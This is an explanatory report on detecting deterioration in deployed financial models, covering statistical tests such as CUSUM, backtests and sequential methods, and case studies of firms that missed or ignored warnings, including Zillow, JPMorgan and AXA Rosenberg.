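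A lender can make a first check on the model after three or six months, instead of waiting 12, by seeing whether borrowers with higher probabilities of default (PDs) are missing more payments.

Both measures can look healthy for the whole portfolio while the model is wrong about one small group, because that group has little effect on either measure.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019 without human involvement, and found errors of this kind. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3%, compared with 9.1% for women. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and Black and male borrowers were among the riskier groups, so accurate pricing should have produced slightly higher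 returns from them.

The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers built a stand-in model from the same data. This model was well calibrated for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but it underestimated risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. To check whether the platform's own model had the same errors, the researchers compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate, since the platform based its rates on its estimate of risk. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

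Adding race and gender to the stand-in model fixed the calibration for every group but raised its AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. An overseer who followed the AUC would have seen almost no sign of the problem. The platform couldn't have used the corrected model, because American law bars lenders from using race or gender in these decisions.

The audit covers a single year of loans, so it shows that the model was wrong about some groups but not whether it was getting worse. The platform also had to infer race and gender from names and addresses. But a lender could repeat the comparison for every cohort, and for borrowers grouped by region, occupation or sales channel. The gap for one group might then widen before the overall average moves, although small groups also produce large gaps by chance.

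### Signals from a trading desk

Trading results arrive every day, so a bank can compare a desk's risk model with actual price moves almost at once. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standard for bank capital, sets out a profit-and-loss attribution test for desks that want to use their own models. It compares two figures for each of the last 250 trading days:

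- The hypothetical profit or loss is the change in value of the previous day's closing positions at today's prices, using the same pricing models as the bank's reported results.
- The risk-theoretical profit or loss is the change in value that the desk's risk model produces for the same day.

The two series of daily gains and losses differ if the risk model leaves out something that affects prices, or if it values the positions too crudely. The bank compares them using the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly they rank the days from worst to best. It also uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which is small when gains and losses of each size are about equally common in both.

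| Zone | Spearman correlation | KS statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Green (must meet both) | Above 0.80 | Below 0.09 |
| Amber | Any other result | Any other result |
| Red (either is enough) | Below 0.70 | Above 0.12 |

The correlation and the KS statistic are both necessary because correlation can miss errors in size. If a risk model shows exactly half of each day's profit or loss, the correlation is still 1. But if profits follow a bell curve, the KS statistic is about 0.16, which puts the desk in the red zone, where it has to use a standard formula for its capital instead of its own model.

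The test can reveal that a model omits a risk before that risk causes a large loss, but it can't reveal a bad forecast of volatility. The desk in the earlier example, whose model used 1% when the true figure was 1.5%, would pass because the test uses actual price moves. The right check for that fault is a backtest, which counts the days when losses exceed the value-at-risk.

The 250-day window also makes the test slow. Suppose the correlation has been 0.95 and a fault makes the risk model's daily figures worthless from today. The correlation over the whole window would take about 40 trading days to fall below 0.80 and about 66 to fall below 0.70. If the correlation on new days fell only to 0.75, the desk would stay in the green zone for about nine months and never enter the red zone.

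Desks can fail the test for reasons unrelated to the model. A well-hedged desk makes or loses very little on most days, so small differences in when two systems record prices can dominate the comparison. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) makes the test a monitoring tool, with no direct effect on capital, until the end of 2029. One reason it gives is that recent failures "may not necessarily be linked to model deficiencies". The Commission also wanted to keep EU banks competitive with banks elsewhere, so the change doesn't only reflect doubts about the test.

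A US proposal from March 2026 would give banks three years before the test results have consequences (PwC, *Our Take*, 2026). Possible changes to the test were also on the agenda at a European workshop in October (Wilkes, *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*, 2026). For now, a failed test is a good reason to investigate a model, though only weak evidence that the model is at fault.

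For an investment model, rising execution costs can come before losses. A fund measures these costs as the difference between a share's price when the model produced its signal and the average price the fund paid, plus fees. In the earlier crowding example, the fund makes £1.70 a share after costs of £0.30. If other funds start making the same trade and the cost rises by £0.10 a month, the profit falls to zero after 17 months, and the fund can see the trend long before then.

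Larger orders and volatile markets also raise costs, so the fund should compare orders of similar size in similar conditions. The measure would not show that the forecast itself had stopped working, because the fund would still buy at £100 even if the share no longer rose to £102.

### What the reviewers' behavior can show

A rise in overrides may mean that the model's outputs no longer make sense to people who know the borrowers, that the lender has started paying a bonus for approvals, or that a well-known failure has made staff distrust the model. The lender can distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the overrides turn out to be right. American bank supervisors wrote in 2011 that a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, often means that a model needs revision.

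A lender can start judging some overrides after about three months by looking at early missed payments, but only where it made the loan. Patterns among the successful overrides can also help locate the model's fault. If 30 of 40 involve self-employed drivers, the model is probably missing something about that group.

A fall in overrides is harder to interpret, because either a better model or less attentive reviewers can cause it. In this example, reviewers see 1,000 cases a year.

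| | Model errors | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Share of errors caught | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 60 | 50 | 40 | 67% | 20 |
| This year, if the model improved | 30 | 25 | 20 | 67% | 10 |
| This year, if reviewers stopped looking | 60 | 25 | 20 | 33% | 40 |

In both versions of this year, overrides halve and 80% of them are right. The versions differ only in the errors among accepted cases, which nobody checks. The lender can find these errors by asking other reviewers to judge a random sample of accepted cases without seeing the model's output. A sample of 200 would contain about 2 errors if the model had improved and about 8 if the reviewers had stopped looking. If the second reviewers spot half of the errors, they will find about 1 or about 4, so the lender may need a larger sample to be confident which version is true. The lender can also plant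 known errors among the cases and count how many the original reviewers catch.

Shorter review times are ambiguous too, because reviewers get faster with practice or, like the law students described earlier, with good software. Comparing the time spent on easy and difficult files is more useful. If a reviewer used to spend 4 minutes on a clean file and 15 on one with conflicting income figures, and now spends 3 on each, practice is an unlikely explanation.

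Reviewers' written reasons can also become vaguer. For example, a reviewer might stop giving reasons that someone else can check, such as "The payslip shows £1,900 a month, but the form says £2,700", and write "not comfortable with affordability" instead. The useful overrides in one of the lending experiments followed specific inconsistencies, so a lender could track the share of written reasons that name a checkable fact. However, a new form with a drop-down menu would make reasons vaguer even if reviewers were as attentive as before. If staff use AI to write their notes, detailed reasons are no longer good evidence that anyone has read the file.

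These human signals are plausible, but the override studies described so far didn't test whether they appear before a model's losses do.

### How early is each signal?

The lead times for loans in this table are rough estimates for a model that predicts default within 12 months. Each runs from when that kind of data becomes available to when the lender has a full 12-month default rate for the first month of affected loans. A slow or small decline would take longer to detect and leave less time.

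| Signal | Typical lead time | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks | About 13 months | A planned change to a form or data feed |
| Stability index | About 12 months | A new mix of applicants whom the model still predicts well |
| Disagreement with a fixed challenger | About 12 months | A fault in the challenger |
| Accuracy estimate without outcomes | About 12 months | A data fault that looks like a change in applicants |
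| More overrides | Up to 12 months | New incentives or a general distrust of models |
| Fewer overrides, shorter reviews or vaguer reasons | None for the model itself, since they show weaker checking | A better model, more practice or a new form |
| Early missed payments by cohort | About 9 months | Riskier lending that the model predicted, or a failed payment run |
| Disagreement with a challenger refitted to early missed payments | 6 to 9 months | The refit itself |
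| Overrides that keep proving right | 6 to 9 months | A lucky run in a small number of cases |
| Calibration and rank ordering on six-month results | About 6 months | Chance differences in small groups |
| Profit-and-loss attribution test (trading) | Varies, as the test takes 2 to 9 months to react and the omitted risk may cause a loss at any time | Price-timing differences on a well-hedged desk |
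| Rising execution costs (trading) | Weeks to more than a year | Larger orders or volatile markets |

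## How soon can deterioration be told from chance?

A lender that makes 1,000 loans a month can usually tell from one or two months' loans whether a rise in defaults from 2% to 3% is more than chance. A lender that makes 200 a month needs about four months' loans. But if they count defaults over 12 months, both have to wait a year for the first results, and that wait usually delays detection more than the statistical uncertainty does.

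### One month's loans

Suppose a model predicts that 2% of new borrowers will default. Out of each month's 1,000 loans, the lender should expect 20 defaults, but chance alone often produces 15 or 25. If the lender flags any month with 28 or more, it will get a false alarm in about 5% of months while the model is sound. If the true default rate has risen to 3%, the lender will flag 67% of months.

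A higher cut-off means fewer false alarms but slower detection. The figures in this table assume that every loan has the same risk and that one default doesn't make another more likely.

| Loans a month | Flag at | Months flagged if the rate is still 2% | Months flagged if the rate is now 3% | Average months of loans needed to catch the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 defaults | 5% | 67% | 1.5 |
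| 1,000 | 31 defaults | 1.3% | 45% | 2.2 |
| 200 | 8 defaults | 5% | 25% | 3.9 |
| 200 | 10 defaults | 0.7% | 8% | 12.4 |

The lender also has to wait for outcomes. If the rise starts with loans made in January, the lender won't have full 12-month results for them until the end of the following January. By then the larger lender will have made about 12,000 more loans, and about 120 more of them will default than the model predicted. Waiting for one more month's results adds only about 10 more of these extra defaults.

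Real defaults are also not independent, because a weak job market affects many borrowers at once. If ordinary economic swings sometimes push the true rate to 2.3%, which the lender may find acceptable, 17% of the months at that rate will have 28 or more defaults. The lender should therefore check any cut-off against how much its own monthly default rates have varied.

### A year of trading days

A bank's losses should exceed a 99% value-at-risk on about 2.5 of 250 trading days. The Basel Committee's backtest, which dates from its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), counts these exceedances over a year. A model with zero to four exceedances is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the amber, and one with ten or more is in the red. The table uses probabilities from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

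| Days on which losses really exceed the value-at-risk | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a sound model) | 89% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19% | 80% |

A sound model leaves the green zone in 11% of years, and a model with twice the intended failure rate stays in it in 44%. The Basel Committee concluded that no single cut-off could keep both false alarms and missed failures low, so it added the amber zone, where supervisors should ask for more information before acting. The bank's capital multiplier rises from 1.50 in the green zone to 1.70 at five exceedances and 2.00 at ten. The increase at five exceedances is 13%, roughly enough to turn a 98% value-at-risk into a 99% one if profits follow a bell curve.

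The trading desk described earlier, whose model assumed a volatility of 1% when it was actually 1.5%, would exceed its value-at-risk on about 6% of days. At that rate, five exceedances would take about 83 trading days and ten would take about 166. The backtest also ignores the size of each loss, so with a value-at-risk of £4.66 million, a £5 million loss counts the same as a £50 million loss.

### Carrying evidence from one loan to the next

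A monthly count starts again from nothing each month, so a lender that sees 26, 27 and 26 defaults in a row never reaches 28. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total instead. To detect a rise from 2% to 3%, the lender:

1. starts the total at zero
2. adds ln(0.03/0.02), or 0.405, for each default
3. adds ln(0.97/0.98), or −0.0103, for each repayment
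4. resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero
5. raises an alarm when the total reaches a height chosen in advance.

| Next results | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 default | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 20 repayments | −0.205 | 0.200 |
| 1 default | +0.405 | 0.606 |
| 70 repayments | −0.718 | 0 (instead of −0.112) |

Each step is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at a 3% default rate than at 2%. At 2%, there are 49 repayments for each default, which together subtract 0.50, more than the default adds. At 3%, there are only about 32, which subtract 0.33, less than the default adds, so the total tends to climb. Resetting the total to zero keeps a few good years from making it so negative that it would hide a new problem.

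The height determines how often false alarms occur. These are approximate averages, in months of loans, and the outcome delay comes on top.

| Alarm height | False alarm, 1,000 loans a month | Rise caught, 1,000 loans a month | False alarm, 200 loans a month | Rise caught, 200 loans a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Every 10 months | 1.0 month | Every 4 years | 5 months |
| 4 | Every 2.5 years | 1.4 months | Every 12 years | 7 months |
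| 5 | Every 7 years | 1.9 months | Every 35 years | 9 months |

Each extra unit of height makes false alarms about a third as frequent but adds less than half a month to the larger lender's delay. CUSUM helps small lenders most. For a lender making 200 loans a month, flagging any month with 10 or more defaults gives a false alarm about every 11 years and takes 12 months of loans to catch the rise. A CUSUM with equally rare false alarms takes about seven months of loans.

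The test can also allow for each borrower's risk. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, bases the score on the predicted risk p and on R, the increase in the odds that the test should detect. A bad outcome adds ln(R/(1 − p + Rp)) and a good one adds ln(1/(1 − p + Rp)). With R at 1.5, a default adds 0.40 for a borrower with a 1% risk and 0.37 for one with an 8% risk, because a default by the riskier borrower is less surprising.

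For credit, *Performance monitoring of credit portfolios using survival analysis* compared four methods in simulations and preferred a CUSUM that allows for how long each loan has been running. It can use a four-month-old loan as four months of evidence instead of waiting until the loan is a year old. The method was meant to avoid false or late alarms caused only by a change in how many customers the lender takes on. In an illustration of the method, *Monitoring Credit Portfolios Using Survival Analysis* (Gandy, 2023) set the alarm threshold so that the chance of a false alarm within ten years was at most 1%.

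### Why do frequent checks produce so many false alarms?

If a lender runs a check every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and an 84% chance in three years. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, found the same problem in simulations of a sound model. When Xu recalculated a 95% confidence interval every month, all 36 intervals contained the true value in only 14% to 18% of runs.

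Many lenders also have several models and several measures for each. A lender with 20 models and five measures for each runs 100 checks a month and should expect five false alarms even if nothing is wrong. The alarms may cluster, since measures of the same model tend to move together.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 100 checks, but this makes each check much weaker. In the loan example, the cut-off rises from 28 defaults to 37, and the chance of catching a rise to 3% in one month's loans falls from 67% to 12%.

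Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that no method that is bound to raise an alarm eventually can fully avoid flagging models that haven't changed. If nothing has changed and a bank waits for the first alarm, every model flagged is flagged by mistake, even if the alarm took ten years. They propose limiting errors in proportion to how long the bank expects to monitor. One of their methods also requires less evidence to flag a model when there is strong evidence against several others, which makes sense when one recession may have damaged them all.

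With very many loans, even harmless changes become statistically significant. Solozobov cites a study by Eck and colleagues of supply-chain models in which every test for a change in the data gave a highly significant result, but none of the changes mattered in practice. A lender should therefore decide how large a change would matter before it tests for one.

### Checking as often as you like

Some newer tests keep the chance of a false alarm below a set limit however often the lender looks. They work like a series of bets against the model. The lender starts with an imaginary £1 and multiplies it by 1.5 (0.03/0.02) after each default and by 0.99 (0.97/0.98) after each repayment. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

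0.02 × (0.03/0.02) + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) = 1

A fair bet like this has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20, so a lender that raises an alarm at £20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so this rule is the CUSUM with an alarm height of 3 but without the reset to zero. The reset makes a false alarm certain eventually, after about ten months on average.

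The guarantee makes later deterioration harder to detect. After 12,000 loans at a 2% default rate, the stake has typically shrunk to less than a billionth of a pound. If the rate then rises to 3%, it takes almost 12,000 more loans for the stake to reach £20.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) deals with this by splitting the stake among all possible starting dates. Under Farran's weights, a bet that starts in month 13 gets 1/(13 × 14), or 1/182, of the stake, so it has to grow 3,640-fold instead of 20-fold. In the loan example, that takes about 3,700 loans, or nearly four months' worth.

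Farran compared a test of this kind with seven common detectors on their default settings, using artificial data. Four of the seven gave a false alarm in at least 90% of runs, compared with 3.8% for Farran's test. But ADWIN, an older method without a lifetime guarantee, gave a false alarm in 0.9% of runs and caught a sudden change after 27 observations, while Farran's test took 77. The guarantee is most useful when the lender doesn't know how long it will be monitoring.

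The outcome delay also means that one recession can affect many months of loans before the lender learns how the first of them turned out. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that simply multiplying the evidence together doesn't give a valid test when outcomes arrive several periods after the forecasts. Unless the lender changes either the stopping rule or the way each result counts, it can't rely on the 5% limit.

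### Has the model become worse, or only the data different?

Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas argued in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) that a monitor should ignore harmless changes and allow continuous checking. Their test raises an alarm when the model's average error since launch is clearly above its original error plus a tolerance. The test requires observed outcomes, which lenders receive late.

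Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan (2024) adapted the test to work without outcomes in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors, then track how often such cases appear. In tests with artificial changes, the method caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. In tests with real differences between American states and years in census income data, it caught 48% of the harmful changes, and 2% of its alarms were false.

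The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that cases wrongly marked as likely errors don't become more common, which the lender can't check without outcomes. The second model was also trained only on old errors, so relationship drift can make its predictions wrong.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents another detector that works without outcomes, for AI models that make predictions from tables of data. It matched or beat 15 other methods at spotting harmful changes in the inputs. But it treats new cases as normal if their inputs follow the same pattern as before, so it isn't designed to detect relationship drift that leaves that pattern unchanged.

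A few true outcomes help to detect deterioration. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined a small number of true answers with many supplied by another AI model, and used the true ones to correct the bias in the rest. In a test on a question-answering model, the true error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for true answers alone. A lender could use this method where an expert can settle a case quickly, such as whether a payslip is forged, but would still have to wait 12 months for a 12-month repayment record.

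These tests are also slow to detect deterioration in a model that has worked well for years, because they track the average error since launch. If a lender's default rate is 2% for 24 months and then rises to 3%, the average takes another 24 months to reach 2.5%. A lender should restart the average regularly or use a test such as CUSUM that discards old successes.

Xu addresses a different problem, using a model that predicts which American mortgage borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, so the model predicts too few early repayments even if it still ranks borrowers well. Xu's method takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only whether those who repaid early were the borrowers with high scores.

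For one model retrained every January, 78% of the monthly variation in AUC, the ranking measure described earlier, would have appeared even if the link between scores and outcomes had never changed. An overseer who reacted to every dip in AUC would mostly have been reacting to noise and changes in the mix of loans. In separate simulations, common industry cut-offs for AUC and the population stability index raised alarms in nearly every run in which that link stayed the same.

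Ignoring harmless changes made detection slower. One version of Xu's test detected a severe weakening in 99% of simulated runs, with a median delay of 45 months. A CUSUM on the model's scores took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81% of runs where the only change was a harmless one in the overall level.

### Where to set the alarm

The lender can choose an alarm height by comparing the cost of delay with the cost of a needless review. Suppose it makes 1,000 loans a month and loses £6,000 on each default. If the default rate rises from 2% to 3%, each month's loans produce 10 extra defaults, so each month of delay costs £60,000. Assume also that such a rise happens once every five years, a needless review costs £40,000, and a review after a real alarm stops the losses.

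| CUSUM alarm height | Needless reviews, cost a year | Statistical delay, cost a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £49,000 | £12,000 | £61,000 |
| 4 | £16,000 | £17,000 | £33,000 |
| 5 | £6,000 | £22,000 | £28,000 |
| 6 | £2,000 | £28,000 | £30,000 |

The best of these heights is 5, though it would be 4 if a review cost only £10,000. The totals for heights 4 to 6 are close, so the lender doesn't need precise estimates, but a height of 3 would be a clear mistake. At 3, about six in seven alarms would be false, compared with two in five at 5, and staff who get mostly false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

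*When to Rebuild or When to Recalibrate Scorecards* (Jung, Thomas and So, 2017) uses similar quantities to decide what to do about an ageing scorecard: the cost of a default, the profit on a repaid loan and the number of new applicants. Including the lost profit matters if the lender responds to an alarm by turning people away, because a false alarm then loses it good customers as well as staff time.

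The table leaves out the 12-month wait for outcomes, which costs £720,000 each time the model deteriorates. Choosing a height of 4 instead of 5 saves only about £27,000 each time, so the lender has much more to gain from using earlier outcomes. Suppose half the defaults appear within six months. The lender would then compare a predicted rate of 1% with a true rate of 1.5%, and with a cut-off of 16 defaults it would catch the rise in 43% of months instead of 67%. It would need 2.3 months of loans on average instead of 1.5, but would start six months sooner and save about £310,000.

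### What no test can do

Every test compares new results with what the model or past data led the lender to expect, so it can't detect a break that has not yet affected the data. An American mortgage model fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 had no data from a nationwide fall in house prices. A test could show that recent loans were doing worse than predicted, but not what would happen to them if prices fell everywhere. Someone has to imagine that fall and judge its effects, and no backtest can confirm the judgment in advance.

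The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that a model is sound. At the lender with 200 loans a month and a cut-off of eight defaults, three months in four pass without a flag even after the default rate has risen to 3%. A monthly report should state how large a rise the test would probably have caught, so that readers don't take the lack of a flag in a small sample as good news.

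## What happened when institutions missed or ignored the signals?

In the best-documented cases, people inside the firm usually had a warning in time to limit the losses. They responded late, mostly because nobody was responsible for acting on the warning or because they had a harmless explanation for it. Blind trust in a model caused less of the damage than one might expect.

### Zillow Offers, 2021

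Zillow's home-buying business, Zillow Offers, used an algorithm's prediction of each home's resale price to set its bid. It planned to make light repairs, resell the home and keep a small margin.

A company that buys homes loses more from its pricing model's errors than the model's average error suggests. Suppose the model overvalues half of all homes by $20,000 and undervalues the other half by $20,000, so its average error is zero. If owners accept only the bids that are too high, the company overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys. A rush of accepted offers can therefore mean either that business is good or that the company is bidding too much.

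In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. It had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. In October it stopped signing new purchase contracts and blamed a labor shortage. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), it soon became clear that the company had misread the market and overpaid. On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business.

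The first explanation was partly true, since Zillow Group (2021) reported that limited resale capacity had pushed some sales into the next quarter. But delays caused by a shortage of workers don't by themselves explain why the homes were worth less than Zillow had paid. The company's public explanation starts with the third quarter's results, so it is hard to say how much earlier managers could have seen the overpayment.

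Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes. It expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. The Inquirer cites a Bloomberg report that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so it may have overpaid by around 8%. This is a rough estimate because the two groups of homes are not the same. Inman (2021), a property news site, reports that the whole home-buying segment lost $422 million for the quarter, including the write-down. Zillow also cut a quarter of its staff.

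Accounts of what caused Zillow's losses differ. Bloomberg reported that Zillow had minimized human vetting of offers so that it could buy faster. Other press reports describe managers who paid more than the algorithm's price and more than the company's own analysts advised. Bloomberg's account implies that Zillow relied too much on its model and should have kept more people checking it, while the other reports imply that Zillow would have lost less by following the model.

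The algorithm and a manager could both contribute to the loss on a single home. For example, if the algorithm valued a home at $390,000, a manager added 4% to win the deal, and the home resold for $385,000, Zillow would lose $20,600 before costs, with $5,000 due to the algorithm and $15,600 due to the manager. Doing this calculation for each home requires the algorithm's original price, the final offer and the resale price, but Zillow has not published those records.

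Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting rather than the managers or the lack of vetting, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". He had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to one in which managers chose to overpay, but former pricing staff also had a reason to blame managers. The forecasting problem was probably real, since Zillow had to predict prices months ahead in an unusual market and its own published estimates could influence those prices.

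The pressure to grow is easier to establish. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes a company statement that the business "would only become consistently profitable at scale". Managers who slowed down to check prices would have delayed the profits the plan depended on. Over-dependence plausibly explains Zillow's losses, but a company can also lose this much money by ignoring its model.

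### JPMorgan's "London Whale", 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In early 2012 its London traders built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Other traders nicknamed one CIO trader the London Whale. The bank tracked the risk of these positions with a value-at-risk model.

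In January 2012, the office's trades helped push the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit for several days. Senior managers knew about the breach, but they temporarily raised the limit and rushed the approval of a new model that was already under review. The office began using the new model at the end of January, and it roughly halved the measured risk although the traders had not reduced their positions. When JPMorgan went back to the old model in May, it restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

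Part of the drop probably came from an arithmetic mistake. The new model measured volatility using the relative change in a rate from one day to the next. JPMorgan's later inquiry found that a spreadsheet divided each change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 104, the correct calculation is 4/102, or 3.9%. The spreadsheet calculated 4/204, or 2.0%. Repeated every day, the mistake halves the measured volatility, which lowers value-at-risk.

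An internal review group at the bank found that the office computed value-at-risk on spreadsheets and that the process was "error prone", according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The bank approved the model anyway and never automated the calculation. A backtest would probably have been too slow to help, because it counts bad days over a year and the bank used the new model for little more than three months.

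There were other warnings. The US Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. A separate model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year, and one of the office's risk managers dismissed the figure as "garbage". The eventual loss was about $6.2 billion. The match was partly luck, and a single result can't confirm an estimate of a rare loss, but the estimate was still a good reason to examine the positions.

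The people who should have checked the traders were in a weak position. According to CFO, the office's risk committee met infrequently, and some risk managers did not think they were independent enough to challenge the traders. A new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built the positions. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan Chase concluded that the office's judgment, execution and reporting of problems to senior managers had been poor. On top of the trading loss, the bank paid about $920 million to American and British regulators in September 2013.

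Over-dependence explains only part of this. Anyone who took the halved value-at-risk in a report at face value was relying on the model too much. But the people closest to the trades accepted the model that made the risk look small and rejected the one that made it look large. Training them to be more skeptical of models could have made this worse by giving them better arguments against the $6.3 billion estimate.

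### AXA Rosenberg, 2007 to 2010

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions using a model that chose shares largely without human involvement. One part of the model rated companies on their earnings and value, another measured risks, and an "optimizer" balanced the two to build each client's portfolio. The account below follows *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order that Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

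In April 2007, two programmers connected a new version of the risk component to the optimizer. Some risk figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the code failed to convert the decimals. A 4% risk that arrived as 0.04 counted as 0.04%, which is 100 times too small. The optimizer therefore largely ignored risks that affect many shares at once, such as a downturn in one industry.

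The mistake went unnoticed for 26 months. In June 2009, an employee working on another new version compared it with the one in use, got unexpected results and traced them to the code. In effect, the new version served as a challenger model. The employee told Rosenberg and urged the firm to fix the error immediately.

Rosenberg was the firm's chairman, had written the original model and owned or controlled 21% of the company. He said that the fix should wait for the new version and that the global chief investment officer should not be informed, and he told the staff who knew to keep quiet. When a director asked about the model's poor results in early October, Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

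| Date | Who learned of the error |
|---|---|
| June 2009 | Rosenberg and a few researchers |
| September 2009 | Other employees, though not every member of the committee that approved the fix for US portfolios |
| November 2009 | The chief executive, from an employee who felt he had to be told |
| 31 March 2010 | The SEC, at the end of the first day of an examination |
| 15 April 2010 | Clients |

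Clients had been complaining about weak returns both before and after the discovery of the error, and the firm blamed market volatility, which was easy to believe after a financial crisis. But clients also complained that their portfolios held too much in some industries, which volatility doesn't explain well. An optimizer that had stopped accounting for industry risk would probably produce such portfolios. Directors discussed the complaint about industry holdings at several meetings in 2009 without knowing about the error.

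The error affected more than 600 portfolios and cost them about $217 million. The firms repaid that amount and paid a $25 million penalty, according to PLANADVISER's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg Units with Securities Fraud*. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million, and the SEC barred him from the industry. The SEC did not specify how much of the loss came after the discovery, so it isn't clear how much an immediate fix would have saved.

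Over-dependence is a fair diagnosis for the first 26 months, because the firm relied on a model whose full code only Rosenberg and a small group around him could see, and most of its overseers could not check it. After June 2009 the problem was concealment. The employee who found the error did what a good reviewer should do, but the fix took between three and five months because the person with the power to order it had built the model.

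### Two Sigma, 2019 to 2023

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, trades on the output of many statistical models. The SEC found that employees had recognized by March 2019 that too many people could change some of these models' settings without approval. The firm did not fix this vulnerability until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, and Two Sigma made trades it would not otherwise have made.

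Unlike a falling accuracy score, this weakness was a warning that someone could damage a model, whether or not anyone had done so yet. Until something went wrong, a manager could reasonably have thought that other work was more urgent. The unauthorized changes also helped some funds and hurt others, so an overseer who watched only total profit might have seen nothing to worry about.

Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that lost money and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, according to the SEC (2025). It settled without admitting or denying the findings. Sanjay Wadhwa, then the acting head of the SEC's enforcement division, said in a statement carried by Mondo Visione, "Doing nothing for years is not the answer." The SEC also found that the firm had broken a rule that protects whistleblowers, which matters to oversight because staff who can't get a problem fixed internally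 may need to report it elsewhere.

Two Sigma depended too much on its models because it kept trading on their output without controlling who could change them. The findings don't suggest that its staff believed the models too readily, since they had identified this weakness themselves.

### Knight Capital, 2012

The failure at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, came from a software release rather than a deteriorating model, but it is the clearest example of a warning that nobody was responsible for reading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the details.

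In late July 2012, a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that turned that function on. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

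In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Senior staff could see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and exceeding it didn't stop the orders. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too. The firm lost more than $460 million.

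Knight had also received a warning from a smaller loss ten months earlier. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used test data by mistake when the market opened, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

In this case, the firm lacked a quick way to stop its system. When losses build up this fast, a person who reads every warning may still be too slow, so an automatic limit would have helped more than a better-trained reviewer. Over-dependence, in the sense of misplaced trust, played little part because nobody was weighing a model's output and deciding to accept it.

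### Why did the warnings not lead to action?

Knight's emails went to a group of people, none of whom was assigned to respond. JPMorgan's limit breaches reached people assigned to respond, but they were allowed to do so by raising the limit. At AXA Rosenberg, the employee who found the error took responsibility for it but had no authority to fix it. The person assigned to respond to a signal therefore also needs the power to stop or change the model, and ideally should be someone who did not build it and does not earn more when it stays in use.

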